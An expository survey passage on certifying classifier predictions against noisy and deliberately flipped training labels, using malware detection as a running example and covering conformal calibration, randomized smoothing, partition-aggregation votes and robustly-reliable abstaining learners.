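For errors that depend on the clean label, such as confusion between similar malware families, the team needs the whole transition matrix. It can then apply the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, with "the set misses the label" as the loss. This correction still works on average, but Penso and colleagues concede that none of the margins, including theirs, is useful for a general matrix. In practice, the many-class guarantee is therefore useful only for uniform noise, which is rare in antivirus errors.

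### Calibration that continues after deployment

Malware changes over time, so files from last year and today aren't exchangeable. Online conformal methods adjust the threshold after each label. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the threshold loosens when the prediction set misses the observed label and tightens when the set contains it. With a 90% target, each loosening is nine times as large as each tightening, so the adjustments balance only when the sets contain 90% of the observed labels. In the long run, the sets reach this rate for any sequence of files.

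With noisy feedback, the method holds the coverage of observed labels at 1 − α. If the noise is uniform, the equation for F_observed applies to the long-run averages too, and rearranging it gives

clean coverage = (1 − α) + λ/(1 − λ) × [(1 − α) − average set size/K].

The average set size therefore determines whether noise raises or lowers coverage. With two possible labels and λ = 0.2, 10% of the calibration labels are wrong. If the target is 90% and the sets have 1.2 labels on average, clean coverage is 97.5%. If they have 1.9, it is 88.8%. The turning point is 1.8 labels, which is 90% of the number of possible labels. Penso and colleagues proved that the same turning point applies to a single calibration.

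Coverage falls only if the sets contain the true label less often than a label picked at random. Even a weak classifier ordinarily does better than that, but a detector could do worse for a while if attackers learned to make their programs look harmless to it. Online calibration can't correct for the noise by itself, because it adjusts only to the observed labels.

Einbinder and colleagues proved a more general result for online methods. The long-run loss on clean labels also stays within the target if, at every step and for every kind of file, the expected loss is no higher on clean labels than on noisy ones. They confirmed this by estimating distances in images after adding random errors to the recorded distances.

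### Noise that someone added on purpose

Local differential privacy is one application in which the noise level is usually known, as Penso and colleagues point out. People randomise their own data before sending them, so the collector can't tell whether any given value is true. Suppose several companies want to pool data on which of ten malware families infected them, without admitting to any particular infection. Each company reports its true label with probability 1 − λ and a random one otherwise, which makes the noise uniform.

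The strength of privacy depends on how much more likely a report is under one true label than under another. At λ = 0.2, a company reports its true family with probability 0.82 and each other family with probability 0.02. This 41-to-1 ratio gives the company only weak protection. Reducing the ratio to 3 to 1 requires λ = 5/6, which makes three in four reports wrong.

The correction still works on average at that level, but the margin is over seven times as large. With 5,000 reports, it is 32 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a 90% target. Reducing it to 4.3 points again takes about 269,000 reports.

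The protocol determines only the noise it adds. If a company's own label was already wrong, or if the company lies, the total noise no longer follows the design.

### When nobody knows the noise rate

In the example with ten families, underestimating λ is safe, provided the sets contain less than 90% of the labels on average, but overestimating it is not. The true λ is 0.2. A team that assumes 0.25 will discount too many misses, and its clean coverage will be about 85% instead of 90%. If it assumes 0.15, coverage will be about 94%.

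This correction needs a lower bound on the noise rate, whereas the Angluin–Laird calculation needed an upper bound. A team can never rule out a noise rate of zero from the observed labels alone, so without other evidence it can safely assume only λ = 0. That gives ordinary calibration, with its oversized sets. An audit can supply a lower bound. If experts find 30 errors among 300 randomly chosen labels, the noise rate is at least about 7%, with 95% confidence.

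Noise that depends on the file's features is harder to handle, and Penso and colleagues leave it open. The more recent *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) treats noisy and missing labels together. It builds on a method that uses privileged information, meaning facts available for training examples but not for new ones. For malware, this might be which engine or analyst supplied each label. Such facts should help most when they indicate which labels are likely to be wrong.

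Using the margin α − η requires only an upper bound on the noise rate, not a model of the noise. If the audit of 300 labels finds no errors, that bound is about 1%, and the team can calibrate for 91% coverage to guarantee 90%. If the audit finds 30 errors, the bound is 13%, and no useful set can have guaranteed coverage above 87%.

But a team that has done that audit may not need the noisy calibration labels. The 300 checked files, with their corrected labels, are a clean calibration sample, as long as the classifier didn't train on them. Ordinary conformal prediction then gives the full 90% guarantee, however noisy the training labels were, and the actual coverage will usually be within about 3.5 points of the target.

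This works less well for rare attacks. If only 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, a random sample of 300 files will probably contain no malware. Calibrating separately for malware at 95% coverage requires at least 19 confirmed malicious files, because with fewer the required position in the sorted list lies beyond the largest score. Those files also have to be a random sample of the malware that the detector will be run on, but analysts are more likely to have confirmed malware that someone already knew how to find.

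## Can a learner prove that no small set of flipped labels would change a prediction?

Suppose a detector classifies an installer by the majority label among its 1,000 copies in the training data, 700 of which are labeled malicious, and treats a tie as malicious. If an attacker flips 200 of the malicious labels to benign, the labels tie and the prediction stands, but one more such flip changes it. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of label flips, wherever they fall, under which a method can prove that the prediction stays the same. Here counting the labels proves a radius of 200, which is also the true limit, so the certificate is exact. Most methods prove a radius smaller than the true limit.

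Counting works because the detector only takes a majority. For other learners, checking every attack is infeasible because there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to flip 50 labels out of 10,000, and each would need a new training run.

### Adding random flips on purpose

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates of this kind for individual predictions. The learner flips each training label independently with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction for the new file. The final answer is the most likely prediction over all possible random flips. Let p be its probability.

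The added noise hides the attacker's changes. If two sets of labels differ in r places and the learner randomly flips labels in both, the resulting datasets are hard to tell apart, so the vote can't differ much between them. One measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) in this case. Moving the winner's share from p down to one half takes a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

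r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

With q = 0.1 and 99% of the vote, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.92, which is too low to certify even one flip. Training more classifiers hardly helps. If 1,000 of them all agree, a team can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%, which certifies only one flip.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of classifiers on randomly flipped labels by using least-squares linear classifiers. The output of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Random flips make this output a sum of independent terms, so a Chernoff bound limits the chance that it falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Because the method doesn't rely on sampling, the certificate holds with certainty. However, the classifier must be linear, and any complex features must come from a network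 trained on other data or without labels.

For the installer, every copy has the same weight, so the formula is easy to apply. The table gives the results for four flip rates.

| Random flip rate q | Upper bound on the losing side's share of the vote | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6% | 12 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻⁵¹ | 32 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻²²² | 56 |
| 0.0001 | about 10⁻⁶¹⁸ | 77 |

All four are well below the true limit of 200. A slower calculation that Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe certifies about twice as many flips. Less noise gives a larger radius here, as it did on three of their datasets. But it also makes the losing share so small that the calculation needs high-precision arithmetic, which became too slow below q = 0.0001.

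A detector that ignores its training data has an infinite radius, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and certifies against r flips. On 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an ordinary network's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels per prediction. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy was 50% against 175 flips.

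### One vote for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's influence more directly. It takes a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. Hanneke and colleagues later used the same approach to limit the average error under targeted attack.

The split has to ignore the labels, or an attacker could move files between parts by relabelling them. Levine and Feizi compute a number from each example's contents (for photographs, the sum of the pixel values) and use it to assign the example to a part. Training must also be deterministic, so they fix the random seeds and sort the examples first. Otherwise a classifier might change its vote by chance.

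Suppose 95 classifiers vote on a file, 60 for "malicious" and 35 for "benign". Each vote that changes sides cuts the lead of 25 by two. After 12 changes the count is 48 to 47 and "malicious" still wins. A thirteenth would reverse the result, so the certified radius is 12. In general it is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

after subtracting one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

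The proof works for any kind of classifier casting the votes, including an ordinary neural network. If the attacker can change only labels, each classifier can safely learn from the features of all the files, provided it uses only the labels in its own part. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 600 flips, and at least half of those in CIFAR-10 against more than 300. Accuracy on MNIST was over 93% before any attack.

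When attackers can also add and remove examples, the classifiers can't share features safely. Half of the CIFAR-10 test images then had certificates for only nine insertions or deletions. The vote still protects against backdoors, where an attacker plants training examples so that a certain pattern in a new file triggers the wrong answer. This protection assumes that the pattern would not fool the detector without the planted examples, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. The same paper notes that bagging, which trains the classifiers on random subsets that may overlap, gives bounds that hold only with high probability.

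Rare classes are a serious problem for this method. If 10 of the 10,000 training files are malicious, at least 85 of the 95 classifiers see only benign labels and will presumably call everything benign. Every new file then gets at least 85 votes for "benign" and at most 10 for "malicious", so the method certifies the "benign" prediction against 37 flips, even when the file is malware. A large radius from this detector is therefore no reason to trust it. To reduce the problem, a team could use fewer parts or collect more malware.

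### When a vote takes more than one flip to change

The radius of 12 assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. If the team can prove that changing any of the 95 classifiers' votes takes at least three flips, the attacker must flip at least 39 labels to change 13 votes, so the same 60-to-35 vote certifies a radius of 38.

In practice some votes are easier to change than others, and an attacker will start with those. If 13 of the 60 classifiers change their votes after one flip, the radius is 12 again, however robust the other 47 are. With two classes, the team calculates the radius by adding up the flips needed to change the 13 easiest votes and subtracting one.

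With three or more classes, an attacker can also close the gap between the leading class and a rival by moving votes to a third class. Suppose "ransomware" leads "spyware", and one classifier needs five flips to switch from ransomware to spyware but only one to switch to "benign". The five flips would close the gap by two votes and the one flip would close it by one, so switching several classifiers to "benign" may take fewer flips overall. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, treat this as a knapsack problem, which here means finding the combination of switches that closes the gap with the fewest flips. Their method, EnsembleCert, solves it for each rival class and takes the smallest number of flips. It only has to check when a rival overtakes the current winner, because the prediction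 has then changed even if a third class ends up ahead of both.

The calculation takes time proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of classifiers. Finding how many flips each classifier can withstand is harder, because training on different labels produces a different classifier.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

For very wide neural networks, a result from learning theory makes this problem manageable. As the layers of a network grow wider, its behaviour during training approaches that of a much simpler method. With a suitable loss, the simpler method is a support vector machine, which classifies a new file by a weighted vote of the training examples. Write each label as +1 for malicious or −1 for benign. The prediction is the sign of

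Σ (label of example i) × (training weight of example i) × (similarity of example i to the new file).

The similarity between two examples is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far training on each one would change the network's parameters in the same direction. The kernel depends on the network's design and the features but not on the labels. Each training example's weight depends on the labels too, so an attacker who flips one label also changes the weights of other examples.

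LabelCert, the method in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), handles both effects at once. It adds the conditions that the best training weights must satisfy to the attacker's problem as constraints. A standard solver then searches for the most damaging labels. The answer is exact for an infinitely wide network, but the search involves three yes-or-no variables per training label, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with their number. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred labelled examples.

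LabelCert's own tests used even fewer training labels. In one, networks trained on 20 labelled items sorted the items of a citation network into two classes. Against a flip of any one of those 20 labels, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust network, which used the links between items, and 22.7% for one that ignored them.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, which counts how many predictions are sure to survive a single attack. Individual certificates are computed as if the attacker could choose different flips for each file, but a real attacker usually corrupts the training data once. With four of the 20 labels flipped, LabelCert could not certify any prediction individually, yet it could guarantee that any single attack would leave more than 40% of them unchanged. The collective certificate suits a team worried about general sabotage, but someone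 relying on the verdict for one file needs the individual certificate, because that file may be the target.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the individual certificate much faster to compute by restricting the classifier. A support vector machine has a setting that caps each example's training weight. They proved that if the cap is low enough, every weight reaches it whatever the labels are. Flipping labels then can't change the weights, and the prediction is a vote among the training examples, weighted only by their similarity to the input.

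Finding the worst attack on such a vote is easy. Suppose the total for "malicious" exceeds the total for "benign" by 10, and the most influential "malicious" labels contribute 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8. Flipping a label moves its contribution to the other side, so the lead shrinks by twice that amount. The three largest flips cut the lead by 9, and the fourth brings the cut to 10.6, which changes the prediction, so the radius is exactly 3. This method, ScaLabelCert, mostly involves sorting the contributions, so it can handle tens of thousands of labels. With adjusted similarities, it also works for very wide networks trained with regularised squared error.

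Combining ScaLabelCert with EnsembleCert on CIFAR-10 surprisingly certified more flips with fewer parts. For networks trained with squared error, the median radius was 219 flips with 10 parts, about 26.5% more than the 173 flips with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts certified 356 flips and 1,200 parts only 82. With 1,000 parts, each classifier has so few labels that one flip can often change its vote, so counting the flips needed to change each vote adds nothing.

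The advantage of fewer parts depended on strong regularisation, which stops a classifier from following individual labels too closely. With weak regularisation, the radius grew with the number of parts, as Levine and Feizi would expect. Levine and Feizi had already certified more than 300 flips for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, which exceeds the new method's 219. They used different classifiers, so the 26.5% measures only the benefit of using fewer parts with the same kind of classifier.

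Splitting the data may not be necessary. A single very wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, a single network had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a number of flips where the best voting method had none.

### What ordinary networks lose

These exact certificates hold for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the difference between its outputs and the support vector machine's shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w, with high probability. That ratio is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and 0.014 at a million, but it must be multiplied by an unspecified constant to give the difference. If an attack leaves a prediction with a margin smaller than this difference, the real network may change its answer despite the certificate. A team with an ordinary network can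 therefore treat the radius only as an estimate.

The certified models are also simpler than the term "neural network" suggests. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues took features from a network trained without labels and added one linear hidden layer, so the part that learned from labels was linear. They describe the low-cap classifier as a weighted nearest-neighbour model. A team could use that model directly, and the certificate would then be exact without assuming infinite width.

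Sosnin and colleagues' method for finite networks tracks the range of values each parameter could take during training under any allowed attack. The ranges widen with every step, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues they soon become too wide to prove anything, especially with many classes. EnsembleCert can also use these looser bounds, and doing so improved on Levine and Feizi's plain vote for a small number of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. For larger networks, the plain vote is still the practical choice.

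### Prediction sets that an attacker can't change

A conformal prediction set depends on the labels used to train the classifier and those used to calibrate the threshold. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, use partitions to protect both. They call a file's prediction set coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. An attacker who wants to hide malware would try to remove "malicious" from the file's set, while one who wants to make the detector useless would add labels until the sets exclude nothing.

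To limit the effect of corrupted training data, the method trains a classifier on each part of the data and scores each label by its share of the votes. It passes the shares through a softmax, which turns them into positive scores that add up to one, because the raw shares gave overly large sets. One corrupted example can change only one vote, so the method can compute the highest and lowest score each label could get under attack. It does the same for the calibration files, finds the most extreme thresholds that could result, and checks whether any label could enter or leave the set.

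To protect the calibration data, the method splits them into parts, computes a separate threshold and prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of the sets. For 90% coverage with 22 parts, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. This minimum comes from a binomial distribution. If each set independently contained the true label with probability 90%, the true label would appear in 17 or fewer sets with a probability of only about 6%.

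That high threshold makes labels easier to remove than to add. A label that appears in all 22 sets drops out of the combined set once an attacker removes it from five, so no combined set is coverage reliable against more than four corrupted calibration files. An attacker who wants to add a label that appears in none of the 22 must get it into 18. In Scholten and Günnemann's test on CIFAR-10, more than 93% of the combined sets were coverage reliable against four corrupted files, and more than 87% were size reliable against 15. Protection is therefore weaker against removing labels, which is how an attacker would hide malware.

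The table gives their results for a coverage target of 90% and 1,000 calibration images. The last column shows the share of test images whose sets were coverage reliable.

| Data under attack | Parts | Coverage without an attack | Average set size | Corrupted examples | Coverage reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
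| Both | 100 for training, 40 for calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | over 31% |

Protecting the calibration data enlarged the prediction sets only slightly. Protecting the training data roughly tripled their average size, to more than three labels out of ten, because each classifier learned from only a hundredth of the images and was less accurate. With this protection, corrupting four of the 50,000 examples could not remove a label from about a third of the sets. Scholten and Günnemann say that the loss of accuracy becomes a problem on larger datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and they leave that problem open.

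Coverage on clean data also needs checking, because the proof outline treats the sets from different calibration parts as independent even though they are all for the same new file. With large calibration parts, requiring 18 of the 22 sets would seem to give slightly less than 90% coverage. In the experiments the parts were small, and rounding the thresholds in the safe direction made up the difference.

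Each part must also be large enough to set a threshold. Calibrating malware separately at 95% coverage requires at least 19 confirmed malicious files, so 22 parts require at least 418, plus more to allow for files that an attacker might delete.

### How large the certified radii are

The table compares the radii that at least half of the test images reached. For Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the half refers only to images that the classifier got right.

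| Method | Dataset | Certified flips | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 175 | 0.35% |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | over 300 | 0.6% |
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST | over 600 | 1.0% |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 10 parts | CIFAR-10 | 219 | 0.44% |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 12 parts | MNIST | 356 | 0.6% |

In a dataset of 10,000 files, 0.6% would be 60 labels. That may be enough protection against an outsider with a few dozen accounts, but it is far below a corruption budget of 5%.

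For the plain partition vote, more data can't close this gap. The lead can't exceed the number of classifiers, so k classifiers can certify a prediction against at most k/2 flips. To certify against flips in a fraction β of n labels, a team needs at least 2βn parts, which leaves each classifier with no more than 1/(2β) labels. That is 50 labels at β = 1% and 10 at 5%, whether the dataset has ten thousand files or ten million. Few malware detectors could learn much from 10 labels, even with good features. This limit doesn't apply to methods that count the flips each classifier can withstand.

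A team can sometimes make the same radius cover more flipped labels by changing how it splits the data. If users supply the labels, the team can put everything from one user in the same part. A dishonest user then controls only one vote, no matter how many labels they submit, so a radius of 12 covers 12 dishonest users. This doesn't work for antivirus verdicts, where the same few engines label every file.

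These methods vary widely in computing time. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear method takes about as long as ordinary classification. The partition vote needs one trained classifier per part, but training them takes little compute if they share features that a single network learned without labels. EnsembleCert took about five seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500, even with images processed in batches. At five seconds each, certifying 100,000 files would take nearly six days on the same equipment, so a security team would probably reserve EnsembleCert for the files that matter most.

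### A radius around data that may already be poisoned

Mohgaonkar and colleagues define the radius around clean labels, so it measures how much later corruption a prediction could survive. A security team usually has labels that an attacker may already have changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues explicitly allow such labels as input to their algorithm, and the vote count also works on any dataset.

The certificate is still useful when the attacker has already flipped labels. If the attacker flipped at most 12, the original data differ from the present data in at most 12 labels. The detector would therefore have made the same prediction without the attack if that prediction has a radius of 12 around the present data.

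However, an attack can shrink the certified radius without changing the prediction. Suppose the 95 classifiers would have voted 60 to 35 for "malicious", and an attacker changes eight votes with eight flips. The team sees a vote of 52 to 43, which certifies the prediction against only four flips. If the team allows for eight flips, it can't certify the prediction, even though the attack didn't change it. To guarantee a certificate for r flips after an attack of r flips, a prediction needs a radius of 2r around the original data. Certified accuracy measured on clean benchmarks therefore overstates how many predictions a team could certify after an attack.

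An attacker who exceeds the assumed budget can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. If 25 flips each change one vote, a 60 to 35 vote for "malicious" becomes 60 to 35 for "benign", and the detector certifies "benign" against any 12 flips. The certificate is mathematically correct, because no 12 further flips would change the result, but it doesn't cover the original labels, which are 25 flips away.

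Accidental errors count toward the distance as well. In the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong before any attack. A radius of 12 can show that a small attack made no difference to a prediction, but the dataset with every label correct is far outside that radius. Even a radius of 1,000 would prove only that the detector would give the same answer if trained on clean labels, and that answer could still be wrong.

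## When can a learner prove that a prediction is correct, and when must it abstain?

To prove that a prediction is correct, a learner has to rule out the other label. A detector that labels every file "benign" never changes its predictions, but it is wrong about every malicious file. Balcan and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues' definition, which covers only whether an attack could change a prediction, would accept this detector as a certified learner for an unlimited corruption budget.

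Stability and correctness certificates can give very different numbers for the same prediction, because a stability certificate counts further label changes and not the labels that may already be wrong. For the installer with 700 of its 1,000 copies labelled malicious, the stability certificate covered 200 flips. But if all copies have the same clean label and the installer is benign, 700 of the present labels must be wrong. Under that same assumption, a team that is sure fewer than 700 are wrong can be sure the installer is malicious.

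### Answering only where the surviving rules agree

Early work on learners that never give a wrong answer assumed perfect labels. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) had a teacher break a complicated concept into parts and teach one part per lesson. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so an early mistake could lead to more mistakes later. Their learner therefore had to be reliable, saying "I don't know" instead of risking a wrong answer. It also had to be useful, meaning that it seldom says "I don't know".

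El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call classification selective if the learner can abstain, and perfect if its answers are certain to be right. A learner that must never be wrong can answer the most files by answering whenever all the rules that fit the training labels agree, and abstaining otherwise. It cannot safely answer where two of these rules disagree, because either could be the true one.

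Suppose a detector's only feature is the number of suspicious functions a file calls, from 1 to 100, and the true rule is "malicious if the number exceeds a cutoff". The training files have counts of 10, 20, 30, ..., 100, with the label "benign" up to 50 and "malicious" from 60. Every cutoff from 50 to 59 fits these labels, so the learner predicts "benign" up to 50 and "malicious" from 60, and abstains on counts of 51 to 59, where those cutoffs disagree.

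Abstaining rarely can take far more data than having a low average error. The surviving rules agree on every training example, so the files on which they disagree include none of the examples. A fixed set of files that makes up a share ε of the population escapes m random examples with probability at most exp(−εm). With N hypotheses there are at most 2^N possible groups of survivors, so

m ≥ (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

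examples are enough to keep the abstention rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 10⁸, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.4 billion examples, compared with 461 for a clean error below 5%. Each surviving rule may be wrong about only a few files, but the learner has to abstain on all of those files together. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that some finite classes really do need a number of examples proportional to N, though simple cutoffs need far fewer.

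For some infinite hypothesis classes, no amount of data is enough to prove a new prediction correct. For example, if the files are points on a circle, all benign, and the hypotheses are straight lines, then some line separates any new point from all the training points. Labeling only the new point's side malicious fits every training label, so the learner must abstain on every new file. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that linear classifiers can fail in this way. They also proved that if the features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, the abstention rate falls toward zero as the data grow.

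*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that this failure can be avoided under every distribution exactly when the class has a finite star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of files for which the class contains a starting rule and, for each file in the set, another rule that disagrees with the starting rule on that file alone. It is 2 for cutoffs, because only the nearest file on each side of the cutoff can change its label alone, and infinite for lines that classify files arranged around a circle.

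### Allowing for wrong labels

If the training file with 50 suspicious functions is wrongly labeled "malicious", the cutoffs from 40 to 49 fit the data, and the learner confidently predicts "malicious" for that file.

Balcan and colleagues fix this problem with a learner they call robustly-reliable. For each new file, it outputs a label and a corruption budget r. The label must be correct if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and an attacker has corrupted at most r training examples. The attacker may alter features as well as labels, and may choose the changes after seeing the new file. A negative budget means the learner abstains.

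Their learner keeps every hypothesis that disagrees with at most r of the training labels. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so it is one of those kept, and wherever they all agree their answer is correct. The learner reports the largest r for which this happens. It can find that number without listing the hypotheses, if it has a routine that finds the one with the fewest disagreements:

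1. Add the new file to the training data with the label "malicious", in more copies than there are training examples. The best hypothesis is then forced to call it malicious. Count that hypothesis's disagreements with the original data.
2. Do the same with the label "benign".
3. Output the label with the smaller count. The certified budget is the larger count minus one. If the counts are equal, abstain.

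The routine has to find the true minimum, which is NP-hard for many classes. A faster, approximate search might miss the best rival hypothesis, and the learner would then overstate the budget.

For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues give a fast alternative. It works with high probability against malicious noise if the features follow one of a broad family of single-peaked distributions. The method uses a version of the algorithm by Awasthi, Balcan and Long to find a boundary with low error, then certifies files that lie far enough from it. With d features and a corrupted share β, it leaves at most a share of about β√d of the files without a certificate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

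### One hundred files and five corruptions

Now suppose the training data contain one file for every count from 1 to 100, the true cutoff is 50, and the team allows for up to five corruptions. If the data are clean, a cutoff of 45 disagrees with the five labels from 46 to 50, and a cutoff of 55 disagrees with the five from 51 to 55. The learner can't rule out five corruptions, so it keeps every cutoff from 45 to 55. It certifies "benign" for counts up to 45 and "malicious" for counts from 56, and abstains on the ten counts between.

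The further a file is from the cutoff, the more corrupted examples its prediction can tolerate. Any rule that classifies a file with a count of 30 as malicious must disagree with at least 21 labels, so the answer "benign" is correct as long as an attacker corrupted no more than 20 examples.

The table shows what happens if an attacker does use the five corruptions.

| Labels the attacker changed | Cutoffs with at most five disagreements | Counts on which the learner abstains |
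|---|---|---|
| None | 45 to 55 | 46 to 55 |
| 41 to 45, to "malicious" | 40 and 50 | 41 to 50 |
| 56 to 60, to "benign" | 50 and 60 | 51 to 60 |
| 1 to 5, to "malicious" | 50 | None |

The last attack gains the attacker nothing, because its five wrong labels, all far from the cutoff, use up the whole budget and let the learner rule out every false rule. The two middle attacks move the region of abstention. An attacker can make the learner abstain on a file with 41 suspicious functions, even though the learner would have certified that file from clean data. Only counts of 40 or fewer and 61 or more, 80 of the 100, remain certified under every attack.

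The region a learner certifies on a given sample is larger than the region it can guarantee in advance. The learner certifies a file if all rules that disagree with at most r of the sample's labels give the file the same label. The advance guarantee covers a file only if every rule that differs from the true rule on at most 2r of the clean examples gives the file the same label. Balcan and colleagues proved that no robustly-reliable learner can guarantee more, because an attacker can flip half of the labels on which two rules differ, so that both rules fit the data equally well.

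A team can't compute the guaranteed region exactly, because it has only the possibly corrupted sample. But it can find part of that region by checking where all rules with at most 3r disagreements give the same prediction. If nobody has changed the labels, this part covers 70 of the 100 counts. The team could use this estimate before deployment to decide whether it needs more data or better protection for its sources.

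More features make the task harder. Balcan and colleagues consider linear boundaries through the centre of a ball over which the files are evenly spread. The share of files without a guarantee is at most π√d(2β + ε), where d is the number of features, β is the corruption rate and ε allows for sampling error. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is just under 20% for nine features and 1% corruption, 36% for 30 features and 1% corruption, and 95% for nine features and 5% corruption. Actual abstention may be lower, but in the last case the theorem ensures a guarantee for only about one file in twenty.

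### When an assumption is false

A correctness certificate, like a stability certificate, can support the wrong answer if the attacker exceeds the budget. Suppose the attacker changes six labels instead of five, relabelling the counts from 45 to 50 as malicious. The data now look exactly like clean data with a cutoff of 44, so the learner, still assuming a budget of five, certifies a count of 50 as malicious.

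A wrong hypothesis class can do more damage, even without an attacker. Suppose that files with 90 to 92 suspicious functions are all copies of a harmless security tool, correctly labeled "benign" in the training data. No cutoff can represent this exception. The learner treats the three correct labels as corruption and certifies the tool as malicious with a budget of 38, because any cutoff that labels a count of 91 benign disagrees with at least 39 training labels. The large budget here reflects only how badly the other cutoffs fit.

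The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the best cutoff disagreed with 12 labels, the team would know that at least 12 examples were corrupt or that the true rule was not a cutoff, but not which. A perfect fit doesn't confirm the assumptions, as the attack with six changes shows.

The accidental errors in the running example, 10% of the labels, also count toward the budget. At that level, the bound on the share without a guarantee exceeds 100% for the linear classifiers with nine features. If the errors are random, the true rule is probably close to the best fit, so a team that knows this can let the learner keep fewer rivals. The resulting certificate would hold only with high probability, and it would not hold if someone had planted the errors.

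### Hypothesis classes that can explain anything

A richer class is more likely to include the true rule, but it also includes more competing rules. A large neural network can often fit all its training labels and one new file, whether that file is labeled "malicious" or "benign". Both counts in the computation are then zero, so the learner abstains even if it assumes no corruption. Only repeated files such as the installer would still receive certificates.

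Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, rank rules by complexity. Given a file and a corruption budget r, their learner outputs a label and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some rule of complexity c_low gives the file that label and disagrees with at most r training examples. Every rule that gives a different label and also disagrees with at most r examples has complexity at least c_high. The label is therefore correct if the true rule is simpler than c_high and at most r training examples are corrupted. If c_high is no greater than c_low, the learner abstains.

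One measure of complexity is the number of times a rule switches between "benign" and "malicious" as the feature grows. Suppose any rule is allowed in the example with 100 files, and r is 5. A rule with one switch can call a new file with a value of 30.5 benign. Calling it malicious within the budget takes three switches, because the rule must turn malicious just before 30.5, return to benign just after it, and turn malicious again near 50. The learner therefore answers "benign" with c_low = 1 and c_high = 3. For a new file at 48.5, one switch is enough for either answer, so the learner abstains.

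In this model the attacker can only add examples, which can eliminate rivals but never create them. The guaranteed region therefore depends on r instead of 2r, and in the cutoff example it would cover 90 counts instead of 80. Blum and Saless also show that if the true rule has c switches and enough files lie near each one, roughly (r + 1)c/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough to guarantee certificates for all but a share ε of files. The learner needs more than r examples on both sides of each switch to locate it.

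A larger assumed budget can reverse the learner's prediction as well as make it abstain. In one illustration, the learner gives a positive label for budgets of up to five, abstains at six, and gives a negative label at seven or eight. At seven and eight, a rule that labels everything negative fits within the budget, and it is simpler than any rival.

For files with many features, a rule can count as simple if its boundary lies far from the new file. Suppose at most five training examples are corrupt (r = 5) and the sixth-nearest example labeled malicious is at distance 0.4. Any rule that calls the file benign must still classify at least one of the six nearest of these examples as malicious, so its boundary is at most 0.4 away. The learner can therefore certify "malicious" if the true boundary is more than 0.4 away.

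This works with any classifier, but someone has to justify the 0.4, and malware that imitates harmless programs brings the true boundary closer to the files that matter. Computing time is also a limit. If complexity instead depends on the smallest distance between the boundary and any example, the best learner can be computed quickly for two classes but is NP-hard to compute for three or more.

### When no rule in the class is right

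Balcan and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for classes without a perfect rule. The team states how many clean labels a good rule may get wrong, such as three in the security tool example. The learner keeps all rules with at most 5 + 3 = 8 disagreements. Its certified answers match those of every rule in the class that makes at most three mistakes on the clean sample.

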